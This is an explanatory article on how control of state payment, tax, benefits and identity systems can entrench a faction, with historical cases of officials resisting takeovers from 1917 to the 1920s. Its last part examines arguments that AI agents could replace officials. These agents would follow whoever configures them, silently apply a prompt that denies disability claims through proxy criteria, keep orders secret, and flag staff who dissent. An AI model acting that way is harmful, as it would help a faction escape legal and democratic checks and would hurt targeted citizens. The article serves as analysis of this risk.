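# Control of State Administrative Systems and AI-Enabled Concentration of Power

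## What administrative systems are and how control of them gives power

An administrative system is the set of records, software, staff and rules through which a state pays, taxes or identifies people, or provides them with benefits and health care. Modern states run a few very large systems, and almost everyone depends on them. Whoever controls one can stop a salary, open a tax audit or cancel a person's health cover without passing a law or using military force.

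The reach of administrative systems usually serves ordinary purposes, such as paying pensions every month. But a faction could use it to strengthen its own hold on power. A faction here means a group, inside or outside government, that uses state powers for that end rather than for their lawful purpose. Until now, any such group has needed the cooperation of many officials, because officials run the systems. AI agents, which are AI models that use software to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human help on each step, could take over part of that work. Since 2025, the US government has also pushed to connect records that its agencies used to keep apart.

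### The main systems

Six kinds of system matter most. The two right-hand columns list what an operator could physically do, including things that the law forbids.

| System | Ordinary purpose | What its operator could do to a person | What its operator could do to an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | Sends out the money that agencies owe | Delay or stop a salary, refund or pension | Cut off a contractor, charity or local government |
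| Tax | Assesses and collects taxes | Open an audit, hold back a refund, seize assets for a debt | Withdraw a tax exemption, audit the accounts |
| Benefits | Decides who qualifies for support, and for how much | Suspend a payment or demand past payments back | Exclude a body that delivers services for the state |
| Health | Enrols patients and pays for their care | Refuse cover, or look up a diagnosis | Hold back what a hospital or clinic has earned |
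| Identity registers | Record births, deaths, citizenship and official numbers | Mark a person as dead, foreign or unverified | Strike a company or association off the register |
| Personnel records | List state employees, their pay and their history | Find, transfer, promote or dismiss an official | Change who staffs an agency |

These powers work at different speeds. A missed payment hurts within days, while a tax audit may run for a year without bankrupting its target. Organisations can be more fragile than people when payments stop. If the government withholds money it owes to a charity with two months of reserves, the charity may close before a court rules in its favour.

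The other systems depend on identity registers and personnel records, though these move no money. A benefits office, a tax office and a bank may all check a person against the same register. One false entry, such as a date of death for someone still alive, can then stop that person from dealing with all three until they prove the mistake to each. Personnel records give a more indirect power, over the officials who run the other systems. A faction can use them to find out who has objected to orders before, who is still on probation and easy to dismiss, and who might be a willing replacement.

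Control of an administrative system gives more power when the system is centralised. US federal agencies decide separately what they owe and to whom, but most pay through a single part of the Treasury, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles tax refunds, benefits, salaries and payments to suppliers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes this arrangement in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026).

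### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic from infrastructural power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with an imagined "Red Queen", who can have anyone beheaded on a whim, but only if the person is nearby. Roman and Chinese emperors were in a similar position, with few limits on what they could order but little ability to enforce their orders out of sight.

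Modern democracies have the opposite profile. Mann calls them "despotically weak" and "infrastructurally strong", and his evidence for their strength is close to a list of administrative systems. The state can tax income and wealth at source, immediately recall a mass of information about everyone, and directly provide most people's subsistence through state jobs, pensions and family allowances.

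Mann treats despotic and infrastructural power as independent dimensions, which gives four ideal types of state. A feudal state has little of either. An imperial state has despotic power but little infrastructural power. A bureaucratic state, the type that capitalist democracies approximate, has strong infrastructural power, but groups outside the state apparatus set its goals. An authoritarian state is high on both, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards this type. A democracy and an authoritarian state may have similar administrative machinery but differ in whether the people at the top have to negotiate before they use it. A faction seeking despotic power in a modern democracy would therefore have little to build, since the tax rolls and payment systems already exist. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) argues that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially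 in wartime.

However, Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "participatory" Britain did. If so, an administrative system may work less well after a faction seizes it. Mann also thought that politicians and bureaucrats in democracies have little power to change the fundamental rules unless a formidable social movement backs them. Individuals and weaker groups have less protection. Even in a democracy, officials can decide in secret that someone does not qualify for a benefit or for citizenship. The first targets of abuse are therefore more likely to be people with few allies than a major party or a large company.

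### Four kinds of control

Controlling a system can mean having at least four kinds of power over it. Legal authority is the right to decide what the system does. Appointment power is the ability to choose and remove the people who run it. Read access is the ability to see the system's data, and write access is the ability to add, change or delete that data.

In a pension office, a person can have any one of these without the others. The minister has statutory power to order the office to stop a pension, but has no account on its computers. The head of the civil service can hire and dismiss the clerks but has no say over individual pensions. A visiting auditor can read every file but can't change any of them. The database administrator could set any pension to zero, but has no legal right to decide who receives one.

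Dividing control of a pension system among several people protects the pensioners. A minister without write access has to ask a clerk to change the records, and the clerk can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. A faction that holds only legal authority needs official cooperation at every step, meaning that the people who run the system must be willing to carry out its orders. The usual way around a refusal is to use appointment power to replace the clerk with someone who may agree, but this is slow if the new clerk first has to learn the job.

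Read access is more useful than it looks, because it can show a faction who depends on government payments, who owes tax, and where they live, even though it cannot stop a payment. It may also let someone take data out of the agency. In early 2025, the US Treasury gave a new appointee view-only access to payment systems. GAO found that this access included copying and printing, and that for about a day the appointee also had write access to one system by mistake, but did not use it. Write access is the most direct kind of control, but on its own it is a poor basis for lasting power, because others can detect and reverse changes made without legal authority and prosecute whoever made them. A faction would want both enough authority to make its acts look valid and enough access or compliant staff to carry them out.

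### From control to entrenchment

The route from running a system to holding on to power has four steps:

1. A faction gains control of an administrative system, through some mix of authority, appointments and access.
2. It uses that control for its own ends, and nobody who could stop it does so in time.
3. Its rivals grow weaker, because they lose money, staff, time or legal standing.
4. The faction becomes hard to remove by the lawful means that existed before.

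The chain can break at any point. Clerks may refuse the order, a court may restore a rival's funding before the rival has to close, or voters may punish the government. A single politically motivated audit is an abuse, but it reaches the third step at most and often stops earlier. The steps can also reinforce each other. For example, an opposition group that has lost its grants has less money for lawyers, so it is less able to challenge the next misuse.

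The fourth step is entrenchment, a term with a wide meaning in the legal literature. In its most general sense, according to Levinson and Sachs (2015) in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, it means that political change has become more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. They distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, from functional entrenchment, which gets the same result through ordinary policy. One of their examples is Wisconsin's 2011 labour law. Without changing any election rule, the state's Republican legislature sharply cut back the power of public-sector unions, which mostly support Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

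Control of administrative systems would mostly entrench a faction in this functional way, through payments, audits and eligibility decisions that each look routine. But Levinson and Sachs argue that once functional methods count, the line between entrenchment and ordinary politics begins to fade. President Franklin Roosevelt, for example, designed Social Security, the US public pension programme, so that no later politician could scrap it, and few people regard that as an attack on democracy. Defining entrenchment more narrowly, as a change that makes a faction hard to remove by the lawful means that existed before, avoids part of this difficulty. Social Security would not count under that definition, because it limits what later governments can do but does not stop voters from choosing them.

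Concentration of power is the broader term, and it is a matter of degree. Power becomes more concentrated as fewer people can make decisions that bind everyone else and fewer others can block them. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the far end of the scale, where advanced AI leaves a small number of people able to make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one institution would fall well short of that, since no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all such decisions. 80,000 Hours treats such a seizure as a possible step towards extreme concentration, but acknowledges that power may stay distributed by default, because most people who hold some of it today will fight to keep it. Capturing a tax office would be near the modest end of the scale, because it could greatly affect one country's politics without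 deciding the future of people elsewhere.

### Military coups and lawful government

Misusing administrative systems to gain power differs from staging a military coup. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* defines coups as illegal attempts by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. A coup replaces those in charge, usually within days and in plain view, whereas misuse of administrative systems can leave every office-holder in place, and the sitting executive may be behind it. Such misuse resembles what political scientists call executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders gradually increase their own power and weaken the institutions that check them. Bermeo finds that classic coups have declined since the Cold War while executive aggrandizement has increased, and that today's mix of backsliding methods is easier to reverse than the older mix. The second finding is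 a reason not to treat every step in this direction as final.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper on AI risk from the research group Forethought, makes a similar division. It separates coups that use force from cases in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks, which at the extreme amount to an "executive coup". The paper focuses mostly on military automation but also discusses the administrative route. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them, including selectively against opponents.

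It is harder to distinguish a faction from an elected government that directs its agencies, as elected governments are supposed to do. New ministers replace agency heads, end programmes they campaigned against and tell inspectors to scrutinise some industries more than others. Officials who obstruct this because they preferred the previous government are frustrating an election result. On this view, a strong central administration that answers promptly to elected leaders is part of what makes voting worthwhile.

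Several signs suggest that a government has gone from directing its administration to misusing it. It may treat similar cases differently according to political loyalty, skip steps that a statute requires, ignore court orders, or withhold records from the bodies that inspect them. None of these signs proves misuse on its own. For example, an audit of a charity close to the opposition may be justified. Checking this means comparing the audit with how the tax office treated similar charities, which needs reliable records and someone independent who can read them.

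### The Department of Government Efficiency

The main recent case is the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Donald Trump created on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and software to raise efficiency and productivity. It turned the US Digital Service, an existing technology unit, into the US DOGE Service within the Executive Office of the President, and added a temporary organisation that would end on 4 July 2026. Each agency head had to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. Agency heads also had to give the service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the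 law allowed. The order overrode earlier executive orders and regulations that might block this access, where the president could change them directly, and told the service to follow rigorous data protection standards. According to GAO's *DOGE* (August 2026), orders in February 2025 widened the aims to cutting the workforce, repealing regulations and reviewing contracts and grants. The report counted 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office over about a year. The temporary organisation closed on schedule. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, far short of its original goals, according to *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026). GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of its published savings estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. The wider DOGE Service continues, and one of its officials told FedScoop in April 2026 that it was adding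 staff.

On its face, the order is an elected president's instruction to the executive branch, but the evidence on whether DOGE staff stayed within the law at each agency is incomplete. Four agencies told GAO that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, including those for contracts, grants, human resources and finances. GAO could not determine the extent or level of that access from what the agencies provided, according to its report *DOGE* (September 2026). *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies also challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

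## Officials' cooperation as a limit on seizures of power: four historical cases

If a faction needs officials' cooperation to run administrative systems, officials may be able to stop a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate. Russia's interior minister, A. M. Nikitin, counted on this in 1917. Five days before the Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd, he predicted that his side would refuse to cooperate with them and leave them isolated, according to a Soviet history on the Marxists Internet Archive.

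Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, made the best-known modern case that rulers depend on officials' cooperation in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that all of a ruler's power comes from other people's obedience, and a large share of it from the obedience of officials. The sociologist Max Weber had argued almost the opposite half a century earlier in *Economy and Society*. He thought that a trained bureaucracy works for whoever gains control of it, and that an occupying enemy need only replace the top officials for the rest to carry on. Cases from Russia and Germany between 1917 and 1933 give some support to both views.

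### Refusal, delay and disclosure

Officials can withhold cooperation by refusing an order, delaying it or disclosing it to outsiders. Refusal is the clearest method, but it exposes the official. It works best when many officials refuse together, or when one is senior enough to be awkward to dismiss, like the US tax commissioner who declined in 1972 to audit President Richard Nixon's opponents. Delay, such as asking for a countersignature that takes a week to get, is safer because it can look like ordinary care. But it only postpones the order, and someone else has to use the extra time to stop it. Disclosure also depends on others, since telling a court, a parliament or a newspaper about an order achieves little if none of them can act on it.

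### Petrograd, 1917: the State Bank

The Bolsheviks overthrew Russia's Provisional Government on 7 November 1917 by the modern calendar. Armed sailors were guarding the State Bank that morning, but the new government, the Council of People's Commissars, could not draw on it. Senior officials of the bank and the Finance Ministry had resolved not to obey the council or deal with its representatives. The historian Sokolov (2008) writes in *Финансовая политика Советской власти*, a study of early Soviet finance, that the council could not get money even for office expenses. Its most urgent need was to pay the Red Guards who had carried out the coup, according to *How the Bolsheviks Looted Russia*, a Moscow Times review of a book by the historian Sean McMeekin.

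Employees outside the bank resisted too. Delo Naroda's *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a newspaper report from the first week, describes protest resolutions in every ministry. When Leon Trotsky introduced himself to the foreign ministry's staff as their new minister, they laughed and went home. The railway workers' union also considered striking, but gave up the idea because a strike would have disrupted the food supply.

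Officials at the State Bank used refusal, delay and disclosure within two days. On 19 November the council demanded 10 million roubles and threatened to break open the vaults. The bank's governing board unanimously refused the demand, saying it had no legal basis. The next day Menzhinsky arrived with troops and a military band and gave the officials ten minutes to decide. The manager, Ivan Shipov, had secretly sent word to the city council that morning, and its members came to protest. Officials then pointed out that the written order lacked Lenin's signature. Two delegates went to see Lenin, who agreed to leave the matter open for the time being, and the troops left without the money. Valerian Obolensky, whom the Bolsheviks soon put in charge of the bank, gave a further reason for the retreat in *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (Obolenskii-Osinskii, 1918). He wrote that junior staff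 and guards who had sided with the Bolsheviks feared the soldiers would loot the bank, and that a strike by all its employees seemed likely.

The council then increased the penalties for refusing to cooperate. On 24 November it dismissed Shipov and eight other senior financial officials without pensions for declining to recognise its authority. After most of the senior and middle-ranking staff went on strike on 27 November, Obolensky threatened absentees with dismissal, loss of pension and loss of their exemption from military service, and he threatened department heads with arrest. An order to the excise service, which collected duties on goods, gave dismissed officials three days to leave their state-owned flats. Many strikers held out despite these measures. They had some protection at first because they had reportedly drawn their salaries up to January in advance.

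Obolensky's group had read about banking but did not know how this bank worked, or even how many vaults it had. They brought in the officials who held the keys, under guard, and threatened them with arrest until they handed the keys over. On 30 November, 23 days after the coup, the Bolsheviks took out their first 5 million roubles. Obolensky describes persuading a cashier to enter the sum in the ledger and the accountants to count it, with soldiers arriving partway through. The junior accountants still at work might have walked out if the Bolsheviks had simply carried the money away. To calm the accountants afterwards, he let them elect two cashiers to watch how the government spent it.

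Replacing the strikers took weeks. According to Sokolov, the State Bank's central office had taken on 650 new employees by 22 December, and about 400 former staff had returned. The American journalist John Reed, an eyewitness, had thought the Bolsheviks had nowhere to recruit because nearly all educated people opposed them. The Bolsheviks appealed to ex-employees serving in the army, borrowed bookkeepers from workers' organisations, and gave the bank's lowest-paid staff a bonus of six months' salary. By mid-December the council was ordering payments of tens of millions of roubles.

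The private banks resisted more quietly. In mid-December they agreed to submit daily cash statements in return for 15 million roubles in banknotes and then 8 million a day, but they falsified the statements and spent the money as they liked. The deal lasted about ten days and ended partly because of disclosure, which this time helped the Bolsheviks. *Из истории национализации банков*, a 1980 article by the Soviet historian Laverychev, recounts Lenin's statement that some bank employees had warned the government about the deception. Armed detachments occupied Petrograd's private banks on the morning of 27 December, and a decree that evening nationalised them. Their employees struck the next day. In Moscow, only a few dozen of more than 6,000 bank employees stayed at work.

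That strike lasted into April 1918. According to Grigory Sokolnikov, who led the nationalisation, freezing private withdrawals helped break the resistance by cutting off the money that had supported the strikers. It took the Bolsheviks about three weeks to get cash and five months to get a normally staffed banking system, so the officials had seriously hindered the new government but not stopped it. In between, there was sometimes nobody to send banknotes to the provinces, and a 1918 report to the finance commissariat blamed nationalisation for wrecking credit and worsening inflation.

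### Berlin, March 1920: the Kapp Putsch

In early 1920 the German government began to disband the Freikorps, armed groups of former soldiers, to meet the Treaty of Versailles' limits on its forces. One of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, marched into Berlin on 13 March and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist who ran an agricultural credit institution, as chancellor. The regular army declined to fire on the brigade. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Government forced to flee Berlin*, the Social Democrats in government called on trade unions and officials to strike before fleeing the capital.

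Kapp had seized the chancellery and the ministry buildings, but he needed officials to carry out his orders and the central bank, the Reichsbank, to pay his troops. The ministries stayed loyal to the elected government and the Reichsbank refused to pay the putschists, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*. An encyclopedia article, *Kapp Putsch*, reports that the new rulers took three days to find someone to type their manifesto, and that the departing government had removed the rubber stamps that made documents official. Kapp told Captain Ehrhardt to take the money from the state treasury by force, but Ehrhardt answered that he was an officer and not a bank robber. Kapp resigned on 17 March, before he had time to replace the officials.

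A news cable sent from London the next day, preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, gave lack of money as the main reason for the resignation. But a general strike that began on 15 March had also stopped Berlin's traffic and cut off electricity, gas and water. *Weimar Kapp putsch*, a page from a school history site, says that around 12 million people took part and that the heads of the civil service either supported the coup or did not oppose it. The claim about the civil service is hard to reconcile with accounts of loyal ministries, unless it refers to officials outside Berlin. A text quoted in Schools History's *Kapp Putsch. Freikorps attempt to seize control* says that the putsch failed only because of the strike.

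The comparison with Petrograd also suggests that the strike did more to bring Kapp down than the bank's refusal. The State Bank had refused the Bolsheviks for over three weeks, far longer than Kapp's government lasted, and they survived because they were willing to take the keys by threat, which Ehrhardt was not willing to do. If another officer had opened the treasury, Kapp could have paid his soldiers, but Berlin would still have had no power or water. The refusals and the strike overlapped too closely for anyone to measure their separate effects. It seems likely, though, that the officials made Kapp look powerless from the first day and that the strike then left him no time to find a remedy.

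Refusing was also less risky for officials in Berlin than it had been for those in Petrograd. The Berlin officials faced armed men, but the lawful government still existed in Stuttgart and had asked them to stop work. An official who refused to work for Kapp was obeying that government and could expect to keep their job and pension if the putsch failed.

### Prussia and the German civil service, 1932–1933

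Prussia was by far the largest German state, with most of the country's population and a large police force. On 20 July 1932 the national president, Paul von Hindenburg, removed its government by emergency decree. The decree (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1932) gave the chancellor, Franz von Papen, all the powers of Prussia's minister-president, and gave the people he appointed to run its ministries the powers of Prussian ministers. By taking over these posts, Papen gained control of the police and the administration.

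Police commanders and senior provincial officials were best placed to refuse. The army detained the heads of the Berlin police and released them the next day, after they had promised in writing to carry out no more official acts, according to Knowledge's *1932 Prussian coup d'état*. The general strike of 1920 was not repeated. Social Democrats and Communists considered resistance, but their movement was divided and the army was ready to suppress a revolt, as Weimarer Republik's *July 1932* explains. Mass unemployment had also made a general strike much harder to sustain. The order came from the head of state, so officials who wanted to obey the law had no obvious rival authority to follow.

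Papen could replace officials quickly because Prussian law already allowed it. District administrators, provincial governors, police chiefs and certain other senior officials were classed as "political officials", whom the government could place in temporary retirement at any time without giving reasons. *Preussische Beamtenpolitik 1918-1933* (Pikart, 1958) cites a count of 540 such officials in 1929, of whom about 450 belonged to or sympathised with parties in the republican coalition. Papen's administration immediately began a purge, retiring many of these officials, especially Social Democrats, and replacing them with conservatives. *Coup d'Etat* (Evening Post, 1932), a press report from the day after the coup, said that an unlimited number of Nazis stood ready to take the vacant jobs.

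When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis could not quickly replace the whole German civil service, and Hitler feared "sabotage" by the administration. In *Beamtentum im Dritten Reich*, Mommsen (1966) finds that this fear was groundless and that most officials were willing to serve the new government loyally, partly because the takeover kept an appearance of legality. Many officials also welcomed the takeover, hoping it would free administration from party influence and restore the central position they had held under the monarchy. They regarded a short-term loss of legal rights as an unavoidable evil.

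The government then changed the law that protected officials from dismissal. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, raised the matter in cabinet on 24 March 1933, and the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April. USHMM's translation, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, shows that it allowed dismissals that existing law would not have justified. It targeted Jews and political opponents, but at first exempted war veterans and some others. The highest national or state authority made each decision, and German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933) records that the official could not appeal. Officials retired as politically unreliable received three-quarters of their pension, and those with less than ten years' service received none. The law set a deadline of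 30 September 1933, which the government later extended several times.

Mommsen's account of the drafting shows that the government was less secure than it looked. Local Nazi organisations were already forcing officials out, and the interior ministry worried that continual purges would leave the state without a working administration. In early April it was also not yet certain that officials would stay loyal if the purge went too far. An earlier draft, probably by the Prussian finance minister Johannes Popitz, would have let the government retire any official without giving a reason, on a full pension. The final law was harsher, although its drafters saw it partly as a return to orderly procedure after months of arbitrary removals. Because the procedure was orderly, ministries had to review every employee and could no longer put off difficult cases. Officials as a group may have had bargaining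 power that spring, but they did not use it.

Even so, the Nazis never built a new civil service. They replaced many people in leading posts but otherwise relied on the old staff, some of whom later used population registers to help identify Jews. Some officials tried to soften or delay their orders. The Labour Ministry, whose local offices employed many former trade unionists and Social Democrats, often resisted the purge. Its office in Chemnitz spent six years contesting the dismissal of a clerk whom the Nazis classed as half-Jewish, until the party let him stay in 1939. But Mommsen also describes officials turning the leadership's erratic wishes into workable law, which made those wishes more effective. Officials who stayed in post to limit the damage usually both hindered the regime and helped it function.

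### Stalin and the party Secretariat

In the Soviet Union of the 1920s, the Communist Party already ran the state, so Joseph Stalin could gain control over appointments without taking over a bank or dismissing a government. Pirani (2017), in *Workers and the Soviet state*, writes that during the civil war the party had become deeply divided from the workers in whose name it claimed to govern. An official who objected to the leadership therefore probably had few allies outside the party.

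Stalin became general secretary in April 1922, which put him in charge of the Secretariat, the party's administrative office. One of its departments kept files on members and assigned them to jobs. During 1923 the leadership drew up lists of several thousand posts in the state and the party that nobody could fill without central approval. This became known as the nomenklatura system. Local party organisations were supposed to elect their own secretaries, but the centre "recommended" candidates and could transfer people who caused trouble.

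The historian Robert V. Daniels described the result as a circular flow of power. The Secretariat influenced who became a regional secretary, regional secretaries influenced who went to party congresses, and the congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the Secretariat. Each step looked routine, so there was rarely a single order for anyone to refuse. The other party leaders were best able to break the circle. In notes dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered unlimited authority and proposed removing him as general secretary. After Lenin's death, senior party figures heard the notes in May 1924 and kept Stalin in post, partly because several of them worried more about Trotsky.

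By the party congress of December 1925, officials who opposed the leadership risked losing their posts. The Leningrad party organisation, led by Grigory Zinoviev, voted against the leadership and lost by 559 to 65. Within weeks the leadership sent a team to Leningrad to replace its officials, and Sergei Kirov took over there. Stalin had needed years to gain control of appointments, but once he had it, he could remove a rebellious city's officials in a few months at most.

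Historians disagree about how much the Secretariat's personnel files explain Stalin's support among officials. James Harris, who studied the party's archives, argues that the department was swamped with requests and could not have hand-picked thousands of loyal followers. In his account, regional secretaries backed Stalin largely because he protected them from local rivals and because they disliked the disruption that open debate brought. If he is right, officials played a more active part, cooperating because it served their own interests.

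### When withholding cooperation works

Officials did not stop a seizure of power on their own in any of the four cases. They helped stop Kapp, made the Bolsheviks' takeover harder, and did little to hinder Papen, Hitler or Stalin. The cases support Sharp's claim that rulers depend on obedience, in that even the Bolsheviks needed accountants to count the money. But Weber was right that most officials keep working under new rulers if the change of leadership looks orderly.

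Whether orders looked legal seems to have mattered a great deal. Officials in Petrograd and Berlin faced armed groups with no recognised authority, and large numbers refused to cooperate. Officials in Prussia received a presidential decree, and German officials in 1933 received a statute. Most complied, including many who had no sympathy for the Nazis. This doesn't prove that legality was decisive, because the later cases differed in other ways. Many German officials liked what they expected the new government to do, and the army backed the Prussian takeover, whereas it had stood aside in Berlin in 1920.

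Having more time also helped factions overcome officials' resistance. The Bolsheviks had several weeks to find substitutes and cut off the strikers' money, while Kapp had four days. Stalin changed the staff so gradually that officials had little chance to start refusing. If AI could do officials' work, a faction could replace them faster and would need less time than any of these did.

### Obstruction of elected governments

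Officials who can stop a usurper by refusing to cooperate can also obstruct an elected government. Voters do not choose them, they are hard to remove, and they may be sure that they understand the public interest better than politicians do. Mommsen (1973) writes in *Die Stellung der Beamtenschaft in Reich, Ländern und Gemeinden* that most German officials in the Weimar Republic, the democracy of 1919 to 1933, saw themselves as guardians of the public interest against the narrower aims of parties. Yet these officials had never been neutral themselves. Before 1918, according to Pikart, the higher Prussian service had excluded socialists and made careers difficult for Catholics, Jews and liberals. In 1916 noblemen held 54% of the posts of district administrator.

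Ministers who inherited this staff had good reason to distrust it. Pikart concludes that few of the old officials considered disobeying the republic, but that they were not always reliable because they did not believe in democracy. The republican coalition therefore used its freedom over political posts to appoint trade union secretaries, party workers and others from outside the service. After right-wing extremists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, the coalition widened the range of officials it could retire at will. Some of its members also wanted to give the coalition parties a formal say in senior appointments, but party leaders rejected the plan.

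Coalition government also limited patronage, because the interior and finance ministers had to agree before outsiders could enter the higher service, and for most of the period after 1921 they came from different parties. The republicans had relied on the power to retire political officials, which helped their elected government to govern. Papen, who faced no equivalent restraint, used that power against them in July 1932, and the ease of removing officials then helped others to dismantle that government.

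One common answer is that officials may refuse illegal orders but must carry out lawful ones they dislike. By that rule, the Berlin ministries were right in 1920, because they were obeying the elected government and Kapp was obstructing it. The State Bank's officials are a harder case. They said that only a government chosen by the whole people could dispose of the bank's money, which was a fair objection to the Bolsheviks. But according to Sokolov, an underground committee of former ministers and their deputies drew about 42 million roubles from the bank while it was turning the Bolsheviks away. Nobody had elected the Provisional Government either, so the officials were taking a side as well as applying the rules.

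How easily resistance can be justified in a democracy also depends on its form. A minister can answer an open refusal, replace the official and defend the decision in public. Hidden delay is safer for the official but harder to justify against an elected government, because the minister may not know about it and voters cannot judge it. Disclosure to a court or parliament fits more easily with democracy than open refusal or hidden delay, because it leaves the decision to a body with the authority to make it.

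A duty to obey lawful orders offers little protection, however, once a faction can write the law. Two weeks before the civil service law, the German parliament had passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, so officials who carried out the dismissals of April 1933 were following a valid statute.

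## How AI could replace officials' cooperation

The Bolsheviks and the Nazis both needed people to run the administrations they took over, and the Nazis mostly kept the old staff. Since 2025, several legal scholars and AI researchers have argued that a future faction could use AI agents instead. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Carrying out a government's orders takes many people.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or disclose an order that they think is wrong.
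3. AI agents can do enough of the work to replace most of them.
4. The agents obey whoever configures them.
5. The people in charge therefore no longer need official cooperation, and a check on their power disappears.

Governments need many people today, and some officials resist, although the German cases show that most of them often comply. It is harder to establish what AI agents can do and whom they would obey.

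### Versions of the argument

Schneier and Sanders (2025) made an early version of this argument in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, three weeks after DOGE began. They describe civil servants as ballast because there are so many of them, and they stay so long, that a new leader's orders often have little effect until the staff change what they do. Changing an AI system's instructions is far easier than replacing tens of thousands of people. Schneier and Sanders suggest that editing a single prompt could turn an automated welfare programme against one group.

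Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a paper for Forethought that advanced AI would let a leader replace both soldiers and civil servants with systems loyal to one person. In one of their scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch, with instructions to put the president's directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign, but the courts allow the deployment and the AI takes over the work, so strikes might achieve little.

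In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein focuses more on controlling officials than on replacing them. He argues that the real limit on US presidents has been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would give orders as president and "nothing" would happen. AI could remove that limit by applying the president's preferences to decisions the president never sees.

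In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) give three reasons why officials resist: the law protects those who refuse to break it, a later government may prosecute those who comply, and officials have moral and political commitments of their own. By default, AI agents would have none of these reasons. They would not leak either, because their developers would have to build them to keep government secrets.

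The law professor Michael Livermore thinks the check comes more from institutions than from individuals. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that liberal democracy depends on officials who argue with one another and with their superiors. A faction could therefore remove the check without dismissing everyone, because officials who work alone and approve whatever the software recommends have nobody to argue with.

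These writers disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Forethought's paper concerns systems that surpass top human experts, which it describes as far beyond the AI of April 2025. Rozenshtein thinks that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. He seems right about routine administration. An AI would not need to surpass top experts to decide whether a 65-year-old qualifies for Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

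A faction could make disclosure of its orders less likely by replacing most officials with AI, without replacing all of them. It takes only one person to disclose an order, so the risk depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each official who sees an unlawful order has a 1% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. If 2,000 officials see the order, disclosure is almost certain, but if only 20 do, the chance that anyone discloses it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Rozenshtein gives the same ratio for Project Maven, a US military programme in which 20 people using AI do video analysis that once took 2,000. Real officials influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent, and a faction would choose its 20 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

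### AI agents that decide cases

Several officials usually handle a benefit claim. They check the application, look up the claimant's records, ask for missing documents, apply the rules and authorise the payment. An AI agent could do all of this and send an official only the cases it cannot resolve.

A government might want to refuse more disability claims from a region that votes against it. With human caseworkers, it has to tell hundreds of people, any of whom can keep the memo as evidence. With AI agents, one administrator can edit the instructions that every agent reads before it opens a case. The administrator could avoid naming the region by requiring extra proof from patients of certain clinics, so that each refusal cites a missing document. An official who reviewed a single refusal would see nothing odd, because the pattern appears only across many cases.

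AI agents could also act on thousands of cases before a court can step in. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn in Lawfare that people would then have to seek a remedy after the harm, and that such remedies are harder to get and may be inadequate. The same speed could help the victims if a court ordered the government to undo those actions and the government complied, because the software could reopen every case within days.

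### AI that checks the remaining staff

Some officials would stay, and AI could make it easier to spot the ones who resist. Rozenshtein describes a "cognitive proxy", a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Staff would have to run every memo through it, and the president would periodically review a sample of its answers and correct mistakes. Presidents today have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the proxy could also predict the president's view on a wetlands permit or a food label.

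Such a system would be most effective against deliberate delay. A manager can already see that a file has sat on someone's desk for a month, but rarely has time to read it and judge whether the reason for the delay is genuine. AI could read every file in the agency and flag those where the reason looks doubtful. Officials would then find it much harder to pass off stalling as ordinary care.

According to Rozenshtein, DOGE tried something much cruder in 2025, using Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. A later email asked employees to describe what they had accomplished each week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was critical to their agency's mission. Neither use was a test of loyalty, but Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could assess tone or dissent. Rozenshtein also notes that Meta could not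 have prevented DOGE from using Llama 2, because anyone can run an openly released model. US law also gives federal employees little privacy in their work messages.

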